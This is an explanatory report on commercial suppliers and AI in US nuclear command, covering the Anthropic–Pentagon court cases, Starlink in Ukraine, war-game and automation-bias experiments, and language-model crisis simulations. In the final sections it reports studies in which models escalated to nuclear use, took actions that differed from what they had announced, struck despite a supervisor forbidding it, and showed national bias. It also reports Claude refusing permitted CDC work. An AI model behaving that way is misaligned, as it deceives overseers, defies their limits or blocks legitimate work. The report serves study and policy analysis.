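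Davies reissued the memo on April 2 and moved the deadline from September 2 to September 29. The new version is almost identical but omits the statement that Anthropic was an "unacceptable supply chain risk". Breaking Defense gives no reason for the change. A likely one is that on March 26 Lin had temporarily blocked the designation challenged in her court, while leaving the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means. Without the phrase, the memo reads more like an ordinary decision to stop using a product.

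### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic in the case about the older law, which Congress passed in 2010 against sabotage by an "adversary". She held that the law concerns covert acts and does not apply to a supplier that argues openly about contract terms. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements.

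The technical findings in Lin's order matter more for nuclear command than the constitutional ones. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not reach, change or shut down a model after delivery, or see what military users typed into it. A deployed copy does not change on its own. To update it, Anthropic must train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it. In the terms used for NC3 purchases, Claude was closer to a product than its reputation as a cloud service suggests.

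The government then shifted its argument from the risk of a remote shutdown to the risk that Anthropic would secretly train future versions to behave differently. Lin replied that the Pentagon decides when to install a new version, and that many other software suppliers could also hide unwanted functions in their updates.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided the other case on September 25 and upheld the designation by two votes to one. It applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines risk more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as holding that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's conduct through training, and that the Pentagon needs new versions because it cannot rely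 on systems "trapped in amber".

Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deception and subversion. She warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label.

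The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the laws define risk differently and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order against all business between Anthropic and military contractors. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court's record made a rehearing likely.

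### The president's June memorandum

Trump responded to the wider problem on June 5, while both cases were under way. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he told national security agencies to use "contractual clauses or other means" to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that personnel depend on, unless the government knows and approves.

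Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head may grant a waiver for up to a year and must report it to the White House within 30 days. Such waivers may already matter for Anthropic because the National Security Agency uses the company's Mythos model, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. Trump gave agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so they could quickly adopt advanced models from several companies. He separately ordered a new version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

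The memorandum does not itself change any contract. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that she was "waiting to see what that looks like in a clause." A remote shutdown plainly counts as disabling a system, but it is unclear from the wording whether a term that forbids one kind of use counts as preventing the system's use.

*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, a pair of essays for the Council on Foreign Relations, contains two views of the supplier rules. Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the National Security Agency, thinks the ban settles who controls a deployed system but not who decides what it may lawfully do, and he wants Congress to set those limits. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks what the country gains by losing access to a leading AI company.

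The memorandum has a larger gap for NC3. Its ban covers only AI systems, so its terms would not stop a satellite operator from restricting coverage or a launch company from grounding a rocket.

### SpaceX in Ukraine

SpaceX began sending Starlink satellite terminals to Ukraine within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022, and Ukrainian forces soon relied on them. That September, Ukraine sent explosive sea drones toward the Russian fleet in occupied Crimea, but the drones lost their connection near the coast. Walter Isaacson wrote in the 2023 biography *Elon Musk* that Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, had told engineers to switch off coverage there. Isaacson corrected this after Musk said that coverage near Crimea had not been on and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it.

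Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. According to Isaacson, he feared that an attack on Crimea could lead Russia to use nuclear weapons. A company's owner was therefore acting on his own estimate of nuclear risk, without the intelligence a government would have. Nobody can tell whether his refusal made escalation less likely. Musk later said he would have switched the service on if the president had ordered it.

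In July 2025, Reuters reported a more serious allegation. Three people familiar with the order said that Musk had told a SpaceX engineer in late September 2022 to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine, including Kherson, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Troops and drones lost their connections. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If the report is right, Musk withdrew a working service from soldiers in battle, which goes well beyond declining to extend it.

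In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said publicly that the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from controlling attack drones through Starlink, a use it had not intended.

The Pentagon was not yet paying for Starlink in Ukraine under its own contract during the 2022 events. It confirmed such a contract in June 2023. The Ukrainian cases therefore show how a company may treat a foreign army with few contractual rights, and are weaker evidence of how it would treat the United States. In September 2023 Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, said the military would need assurances that commercial systems would be available before it could rely on them in wartime.

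On June 5, 2025, after Trump suggested canceling Musk's government contracts, Musk posted that SpaceX would begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft immediately. Dragon was the only American spacecraft in regular service for carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. Musk withdrew the threat within hours, and SpaceX kept flying Dragon. The Wall Street Journal reported in July that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that most were too important to cancel.

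The Pentagon's leverage over a supplier depends largely on whether it can buy a substitute. It could exclude Anthropic because OpenAI, Google and xAI were ready to sell it similar models, and OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks shortly after the talks failed. SpaceX would be much harder to replace, because a rival cannot build a fleet of rockets or several thousand satellites in six months.

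### Powers used and powers threatened

The word "control" covers several powers in these disputes. Suppliers can refuse terms, withdraw a service or change a product, and the government can exclude a supplier or compel it to cooperate.

| Power | Who holds it | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing terms or a request | Supplier | Used: Anthropic refused "all lawful uses" in 2026, and Musk refused to extend Starlink to Crimea in 2022 |
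| Withdrawing a service | Supplier | Disputed in Ukraine, where SpaceX denies the Kherson report; threatened and taken back for Dragon in 2025 |
| Changing the product | Supplier | Used in Ukraine, where SpaceX limited drone control; hypothetical for Claude on military systems |
| Excluding a supplier | Government | Used against Anthropic in 2026; one court upheld it and another struck down parts of it |
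| Compelling a supplier | Government | Threatened against Anthropic under the Defense Production Act, but not used |

In the Anthropic case, the government, not the company, cut off the technology. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Hegseth required the company to keep providing Claude during the phase-out. But a commander who loses a tool in a crisis faces much the same problem whether a company or a cabinet secretary withdrew it.

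No supplier is publicly known to have used any of these powers against NC3. The nearest precedents involve intelligence analysis, a foreign army's communications and a civilian spacecraft.

### What a contract can guarantee

A contract offers the most protection when the government already holds what it needs. If the military runs a fixed copy of a model on its own computers, a supplier that later objects cannot stop that copy from running. The military then needs the contract only for support and new versions, which it can usually do without for a few weeks. If a company runs the system, as SpaceX runs Starlink, the military is relying on the company's promise about how its staff will behave.

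Courts work too slowly to enforce a supplier's promise not to cut a link in a crisis. Anthropic filed its emergency request to suspend the designation on March 11, and the D.C. Circuit took four weeks to refuse it. The judges were also reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government might get a faster ruling if it sued a supplier, but not within the minutes available for a missile warning. Penalties and the threat of losing future business can deter a company from cutting a link, but they cannot restore it afterward.

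Even a fixed copy of a model can refuse a task. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, which Anthropic had built with stricter safeguards. Nobody had switched anything off, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. A planner who asked a model an unusual question about nuclear targets in a crisis could meet the same kind of refusal, with no time to arrange a fix. A contract clause against disabling the system might not apply, since the model would be working as trained. Military staff could find many such refusals beforehand by testing the model on realistic requests.

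Having several suppliers helps only if a second system is ready. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude and then restarted that period, and its contractors needed weeks to find out where they used it. An office that wants to switch within an hour needs another model already installed and approved, with staff who have practiced on it. The two models should also run on different clouds, or one company's decision could cut off access to both.

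## Experiments with people: war games and surveys

Because nobody can rehearse a real nuclear crisis, researchers have put people in imaginary ones and changed one feature at a time. *Evidence of the unthinkable*, a journal article about such games, opens with a remark by the British defense official Michael Quinlan that there is "no empirical data beyond 1945" on how events might unfold after nuclear use. Experiments can show whether people who doubt their own NC3, or who take advice from a machine, choose differently from people who don't, but they can't supply the data Quinlan said was missing.

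### A war game about hacked nuclear command

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran the same crisis game with 580 players in 115 teams over about two years. They held it at military colleges, universities and a nuclear weapons laboratory, and online. Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbor over a border region.

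In the first scenario, the neighbor stirred up an uprising, took over the region and threatened to use any means to hold it, including nuclear weapons. In the second, it invaded, mobilized its nuclear forces and considered using them first. Teams wrote a response plan for each scenario, choosing from sixteen kinds of action. The two scenarios took about three hours in total.

The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four groups. The first group had a cyber exploit, a way to break into the neighbor's NC3 that would probably work and would stop the neighbor from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown time. The second group learned that the neighbor had the same kind of exploit against them. The third group was in both situations, and the fourth was in neither.

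| What the team was told | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and weakness | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | None provided | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | None provided | 0% |

The exploit was so attractive that, in the second scenario, just over 30 percent of the teams without one wrote one into their plans anyway. In the first scenario, 45 percent of the teams with only the exploit used it, compared with about half that share of the teams that also had a weakness. Fear of retaliation in kind therefore seems to have held some teams back in the milder crisis, but not in the severe one.

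No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. If the four groups were about the same size, the percentages for the second mean that about nine teams did, six with only the exploit and three with both. By chance, all nine would fall in the half of the sample that had an exploit about once in 700 tries, so the link between exploits and nuclear use is probably real within the game. The difference between six and three means little, because chance would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time.

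Schneider and colleagues attribute the link to overconfidence. The handouts described the exploit and the weakness in almost the same uncertain terms, but players trusted their own exploit more than they feared the enemy's. Many then planned to destroy the neighbor's nuclear forces while its command system was down. Forty-three teams described such plans in the second scenario, and all but four of those plans relied on hacking NC3, alone or combined with air strikes and other attacks.

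### How players reacted to their own weakness

In this game, no team that had only the NC3 weakness struck first, although much of the theory of crisis stability predicts that a country afraid of losing its NC3 will be tempted to. On those teams, 60 percent of players said the weakness made them more restrained about nuclear use in the first scenario, and 48 percent said so in the second. One player explained that there were "doubts on [whether] our nuclear deterrence was real."

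The game's design probably accounts for some of this restraint. The neighbor's exploit would have stopped the players from launching, so a team that expected the neighbor to use it had reason to doubt that its own first strike would work. By contrast, losing a warning satellite or an intelligence feed leaves a country able to launch its missiles but less sure what is happening. Most of the documented commercial services around NC3 supply information or routine communications, so the game did not test the failure that a commercial outage would most likely cause.

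Some teams responded to the weakness by loosening control over their weapons. One authorized lower-level commanders to retaliate if the enemy attacked either the country or its NC3, and told the neighbor it had done so. Others wanted a computer to launch automatically. *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, a magazine article reposted by Reader Supported News, reports that Schneider found the demand for automation the most unsettling result, but that players seldom explained how such a system would work or whether anyone could build it before the crisis ended. Their plans are therefore better evidence of what players wanted than of what a government could do.

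The game is relevant to commercial supply mainly because of how the teams with an exploit behaved, although it did not vary who supplied the NC3 equipment. An enemy can buy a copy of a commercial product and search it for flaws at leisure, which it usually can't do with custom military equipment. If the enemy found a flaw and believed it gave access to American NC3, it might become bolder, as those teams did, even if the belief was wrong. Schneider and colleagues recommend networks with fewer central hubs and more alternative paths, partly because these would make an attacker less confident.

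### What war-game researchers say to their critics

One objection to such games is that the players are not presidents. In this game, 56 percent of players had at least fifteen years' professional experience, but only 16 percent described themselves as nuclear experts, and 71 percent were American. Some sessions drew mostly naval officers, others mostly students. The researchers accept that results might differ across cultures and types of expertise, and suggest analyzing each separately.

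The stakes are also low, since nobody dies if a team chooses badly. War-game researchers reply that a long discussion in a small group engages people. Schneider told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that her games resemble a National Security Council meeting more than a board game. Schelling, who ran crisis games for American officials, recalled that participants came to treat the games as something that could be real. When the researchers gave the same scenario to players online and to survey respondents, 97.5 percent of the players answered questions about it correctly, compared with 73 percent of the respondents. This shows that the players paid attention, but not that they felt what a leader would feel.

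Each scenario had only one move and no live opponent. The researchers point out that players still thought ahead, writing "if they do this, we do that" plans and saving the exploit for later. But no team faced retaliation or saw its exploit fail, so the game could not show whether players would stay overconfident after a setback. The three-hour playing time matters less, since it is much shorter than a crisis lasting weeks but far longer than a president would have after a missile warning.

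Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that the exploit was also unrealistically powerful. They chose it deliberately, reasoning that if an extreme cyber threat changed nothing, a weaker one would not either. That reasoning supports their finding on weakness, since even a severe weakness did not lead players to strike first. It doesn't support their finding on the exploit, which did change behavior, because a real exploit would be less reliable and might not make leaders as bold.

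For these reasons, the 9 percent of teams that used nuclear weapons is not an estimate of how often real governments would. Comparisons between groups are more reliable because every group played under the same artificial conditions.

### When people follow a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject its advice even when it is good. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, they then received an adviser's opinion and could change their answer.

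Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right. Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. The researchers conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that people learn its limits as they gain more.

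The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. The part of the curve for people who know AI well is also based on relatively few participants, since three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

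Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the comparison group 9.0 percent. When the researchers looked only at rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjusted for skill, age, sex and attitudes to AI, the estimates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the comparison group.

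The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the researchers could not assign people at random to attend West Point. The public sample also dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Cadets were better at the task, getting 77 percent correct in practice compared with 52 percent for the public, though the researchers adjusted for this.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which they interpret as widespread aversion. That figure is probably too high. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals of 516 trials for cadets and 1,592 for the public are about what they would get by counting every easy round with AI advice. If so, many of the "rejections" came from people who had already answered correctly and had no reason to change.

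Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, 8.5 percent of the time compared with 4.6 percent. This is sensible if the description is accurate, but it may be out of date if the adviser is a hosted model that has changed since its tests. The experiment did not examine this, because participants knew only the description of each adviser.

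The researchers also could not measure how often people miss something because a machine has failed to flag it, since participants always gave their own answer before hearing the adviser's. A missile warning officer who had learned to rely on automatic alerts might make that mistake.

### Officers and military AI

By contrast, an experiment with 2,015 Israeli military personnel provided strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would endanger many civilians, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The researchers tested how a close copy of an AI system used to select targets affected combat decisions. Features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion and led participants to evaluate the recommendations more carefully.

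These results are consistent with the aircraft experiments because the consequences of rejecting advice differ. An officer who rejects a recommended target usually decides not to strike, which is the cautious choice when civilians are nearby. In missile warning, rejecting a false alarm could prevent a war, but rejecting a true one could leave the president without time to respond. Neither general trust nor general distrust would be safe, and a tendency measured in targeting may not carry over to missile warning.

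*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) studies a group closer to the people who advise presidents. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare mid-career and senior officers for higher command, about trusting AI in strategic decisions. He used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge descriptions whose features vary at random. According to his article *Trust but Verify*, published by the Modern War Institute, the descriptions varied nine features of military AI, covering how the military uses it, for what outcomes and with what oversight. The survey measured what officers said they would trust, which may differ from what they would do with a warning on the screen and a few minutes to act.

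None of these experiments tested officers on AI advice during a nuclear crisis. This is a large gap because planners often justify AI in NC3 by its supposed effect on human decisions. After a 2025 workshop, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2025) reported that key assumptions behind this argument were still untested, including that AI would reduce decision time and increase stability.

### Threats carried out by a machine

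In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) asked how people would respond to an enemy that had automated its nuclear launch. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks its forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version President Putin keeps control of the decision, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. Intelligence agencies confirm the threat in both versions.

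The theory is that a machine makes a reckless threat easier to believe because it would carry it out regardless of the consequences. Schwartz and Horowitz compare a leader who installs such a machine to a driver in a game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel. They tested the theory on two samples of the British public and one of members of Parliament (MPs).

| Sample | Belief that Russia would carry out its threat | Willingness to defy the threat |
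|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower; 20% strongly opposed defiance, compared with 10.9% without automation |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher with automation | No statistically significant difference |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | About 39% in both versions | Support for defiance about 9 points lower with automation |

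In the first experiment, participants read that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. The researchers dropped this wording from later experiments because it might have exaggerated the contrast. The public still found the automated threat more believable, but the effect on willingness to defy it was no longer clear.

The MPs' answers are harder to explain. Automation was supposed to make them back down by making them more convinced that Russia would use nuclear weapons. It made them less willing to defy Russia, but no more convinced that Russia would use the weapons. The researchers suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought retreat would be easier to justify to voters. Because each MP saw both versions, in random order, some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. Schwartz and Horowitz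 cite research suggesting that this seldom distorts results, but with only 117 people the finding needs repeating.

Many people were willing to defy even the automated threat. In the first experiment, between 42 and 47 percent supported using force, depending on the version. The public, but not the MPs, also thought an automated system was more likely to launch by mistake. The difference was about 13 percentage points in the first experiment.

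Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 paired experiments in which political elites and ordinary people generally responded to changes in a scenario in similar ways. This makes using the public to predict how leaders would behave less of a problem. Other studies have found large differences between the two groups in their overall support for using nuclear weapons, so the direction of an effect may carry over to leaders better than the level of support does.

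Together with the cyber war game, these results suggest how a weakness in NC3 might lead a government to automate its forces. Some players did so because they feared losing control of their forces, and the British samples suggest that automation might also give a government bargaining power. This applies more to adversaries than to the United States, because the United States has pledged to keep a human in the loop.

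Schwartz and Horowitz did not vary who built or ran the launch system. A commercial supplier could weaken the threat in one respect, because a company able to update or disable the system could restore the threatening country's ability to back down.

### An experiment on ownership

None of the experiments described here is known to have varied who owned or ran the technology, so a game about commercial supply would need a different design. The Institute for Security and Technology has held a tabletop exercise on the risks of AI in nuclear command. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* cites that exercise while urging governments and think tanks to fund more experimental games.

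Officers could play the leaders of a country fighting a conventional war against a nuclear-armed enemy when a link carrying missile-warning data stops transmitting. The organizers would randomly tell some players that the military owned and ran the link, others that a company ran it for the government, and the rest that it was a commercial service with civilian customers. All players would lose the same data for the same length of time and have the same backup radars. Otherwise, a difference between the groups might reflect how much data they lost rather than who owned the link.

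Each player would privately estimate the chance that a nuclear attack was coming. The link's operator would then tell half of them that a software update had failed and tell the others nothing, and all would estimate again. This would show whether people believe a company's explanation as readily as a military unit's. An extra group could learn that the company had restricted the service on purpose. Finally, players would choose whether to wait, raise the alert level, disperse their missiles or attack the enemy's anti-satellite weapons.

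In the earlier numerical example, a commercial disruption was less alarming than the loss of a military satellite because commercial disruptions were more common. Real officers might not take this difference into account, or they might give it too much weight and dismiss a real attack. To test for the second error, some games should include later radar data that shows missiles on the way.

Nuclear use would be a poor main outcome because it is rare in games. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 10 and 20 percent of teams, by the usual statistical standard, the organizers would need about 200 teams in each group. Schneider and colleagues had about 29. Asking individual officers to estimate probabilities would require far fewer people. About 100 officers in each group would be enough to detect a difference of 10 percentage points if their answers had a standard deviation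 of 25 points. The organizers could therefore survey several hundred officers first, then run a team game using the versions that had produced the largest differences.

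## Experiments with AI models: simulated crises and the problem of rare events

A researcher can run a language model through a simulated crisis thousands of times in a few days, while recruiting several hundred officers for a war game can take years. Such simulations have led to alarming headlines about AI and nuclear weapons, but they provide little evidence about missile warning, where the main difficulty is that real attacks are extremely rare.

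### Payne's tournament

The best-known study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), had three commercial models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games, including three in which a model faced a copy of itself.

Both sides moved at the same time. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. It picked from 30 options described in words, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne ranked the options on a numerical scale that the models could not see. The side that chose the higher option gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the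 game. Each nuclear-level choice also had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally moving one to three steps higher, and the opponent saw only the resulting action.

Payne counted how often each model reached four levels, as a share of its 14 games.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signaling, such as an alert or a test explosion | 100% | 100% | 93% |
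| Tactical nuclear use or anything higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities or anything higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

In 20 of the 21 games (95 percent), at least one side reached the second level, which Payne calls tactical nuclear use. He told Axios that the models were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, the announcement from his university, King's College London, says instead that models threatened nuclear strikes in 95 percent of scenarios.

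The difference matters because the second level includes two higher options that are only threats. Payne notes that models made such threats three times before either side had used a nuclear weapon. If these threats came in three separate games with no later use, nuclear weapons would have been used in 17 games, or 81 percent. The counts also include accidents. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war, but accidents twice raised its lower choices to that level.

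Even 81 percent would be high, but it is a share of whole games, each with many chances to use a weapon. King's College London reports 329 turns in total, which means about 600 choices before the final turns. Payne counts 28 of those choices, less than 5 percent, at the second level or above.

### Deadlines and scoring

Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the second level in 17 percent of its games and lost all four against the other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in every game and won six of eight. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline and two of six with one.

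Payne acknowledges that the deadline may not explain the whole change, because the deadline games also had more frightening storylines. In one scenario, which included the warning that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction", Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn. This was the only time any model did so deliberately.

The models also differed in how often their actions matched their announcements. Claude's matched 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels its actions exceeded its announcements 70 percent of the time. Gemini's matched only half the time overall. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signaling in 40 turns.

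No model chose any of the eight options for concession or withdrawal. Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier for models to learn than surrender, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The scoring is a simpler explanation, because a concession gave up territory, the only measure of victory, while civilian deaths did not lower a model's score. But GPT-5.2 showed restraint in the open-ended games even though this was making it lose, so scoring can't fully explain the models' behavior.

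In a blog post, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne wrote that he wanted to know why the models acted as they did, as well as what they chose. The study is more useful for that purpose than for estimating how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike, because twenty-one games are too few for firm statistics and developers have since released newer models.

### Other simulated crises

Earlier studies used models that are now obsolete. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run invented countries. All five escalated in hard-to-predict ways, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The two groups' choices broadly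 overlapped, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected their answers.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that tested 12 later models. The results were similar, including nuclear strikes that a supervisor had forbidden, and models with stronger reasoning did no better.

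Other games have been calmer. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves in their own words instead of choosing from a menu. They avoided war even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

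League and Dawson suggest that the game's objectives, rather than a tendency in the models, cause escalation. They contrast this with Panda and Reddie's view, in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), that escalation comes from training text that contains far more about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson say they ran each version too few times to tell which explanation is right. Both could be, since an order to win might lead a model to draw on the coercive strategies in its training text.

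*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the London defense think tank RUSI, describes another set of simulations in which nuclear use was usually limited and most games ended in stalemate or bargaining. The rate of nuclear use therefore depends heavily on how researchers design the game.

### Inconsistent answers

A planner is more likely to ask a model a single question than to let it play a whole crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested this simpler use. The team came from CSIS and from Scale AI, Thunderforge's main contractor. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The team then created different versions by changing which country the model was advising and adding sentences that increased the pressure. Eight models answered each version five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

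In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. No model recommended nuclear use in more than 2 percent of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, and the share of answers that recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for Zhipu's GLM.

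A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some of this variation came from the test, because the researchers shuffled the order of the options and used a setting that makes a model's output partly random. But the order had little effect on the escalation answers, and commercial chatbots normally use some randomness too. The study had no human comparison, so it doesn't show whether experts would have been more consistent.

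In Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers about escalation but also recommended nuclear use most often. Scale AI warns against using the results to rank models for nuclear decision support.

The models' recommendations depended more on which country they were advising than on added pressure. Models recommended a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues point out that some differences between countries may be reasonable because their nuclear doctrines differ.

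Wording had a much larger effect in Touchent's (2026) *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, in which nine models advised a country that could destroy a rival without risk of retaliation. Touchent presented the choice as a move in a board game because some models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. In the version where the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and none in Japanese. The English rate rose to 93 percent when the prompt also told the model to reason in English, and was 37 percent when it told the model to reason in Japanese.

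An instruction about language, which an office might add for convenience, therefore changed the recommendation more than the pressure sentences did in Jensen's study. The result may not apply to realistic planning, because the prompt left out civilians and told the model that its leaders expected to win. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of the language.

Few public tests cover models released in the second half of 2026. One is an informal blog experiment, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), which asked models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their own country's civilians. The strike would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. The scenario did not involve nuclear weapons, despite the title. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never chose to strike in 32 runs when the other side's civilians were American, but it did so 27 times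 when they were Chinese. The pattern was weaker in the smaller Haiku 5.5 and absent in the larger Opus 5.5.

Fitoussi also reversed the roles. Sonnet 5.5 struck China in 10 of 12 runs when acting for the United States, but never struck the United States when acting for China. The samples are small, but the difference is too large to be chance. A planner who used this model to predict a Chinese leader's behavior might expect far too much restraint.

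### From playing a leader to advising one

No government has proposed letting a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep that decision. The more immediate question is whether a model's advice or summary would change what a person decides.

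The model studies described here did not measure this, because no person received the advice. The automation-bias experiments concerned aircraft identification. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, describes unclassified war games in which intelligence officers use AI assistants for analysis and decisions. Such games could be used to run the missing experiment.

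That experiment could be fairly simple. Two equal groups of officers would read one-page summaries of the same forty intelligence reports and estimate the chance of an attack. One group's summary would include an analyst's doubts about two suspected missile launchers, and the other's would leave out those doubts. A third group could read the original reports, to show how far each summary had shifted people's estimates.

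Until someone runs a test like this, the inconsistency results support the modest precaution of asking a model the same question several times, with different wording, because an officer who asks once sees only one of the answers it might have given. Repeated questions would reveal some of the instability, but they would also produce more text to read. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis and amplify their blind spots.

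Simulations can also influence policy before a crisis if planners use them to predict how an enemy would respond. Matlin (2026), in *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, argues that no war game run with language models should inform plans or doctrine without a safety case that outsiders can audit. For now, Matlin would use such games only to look for failures in the models. This limit is sensible because the results change so much with the rules of the game.

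### Why most alarms would be false

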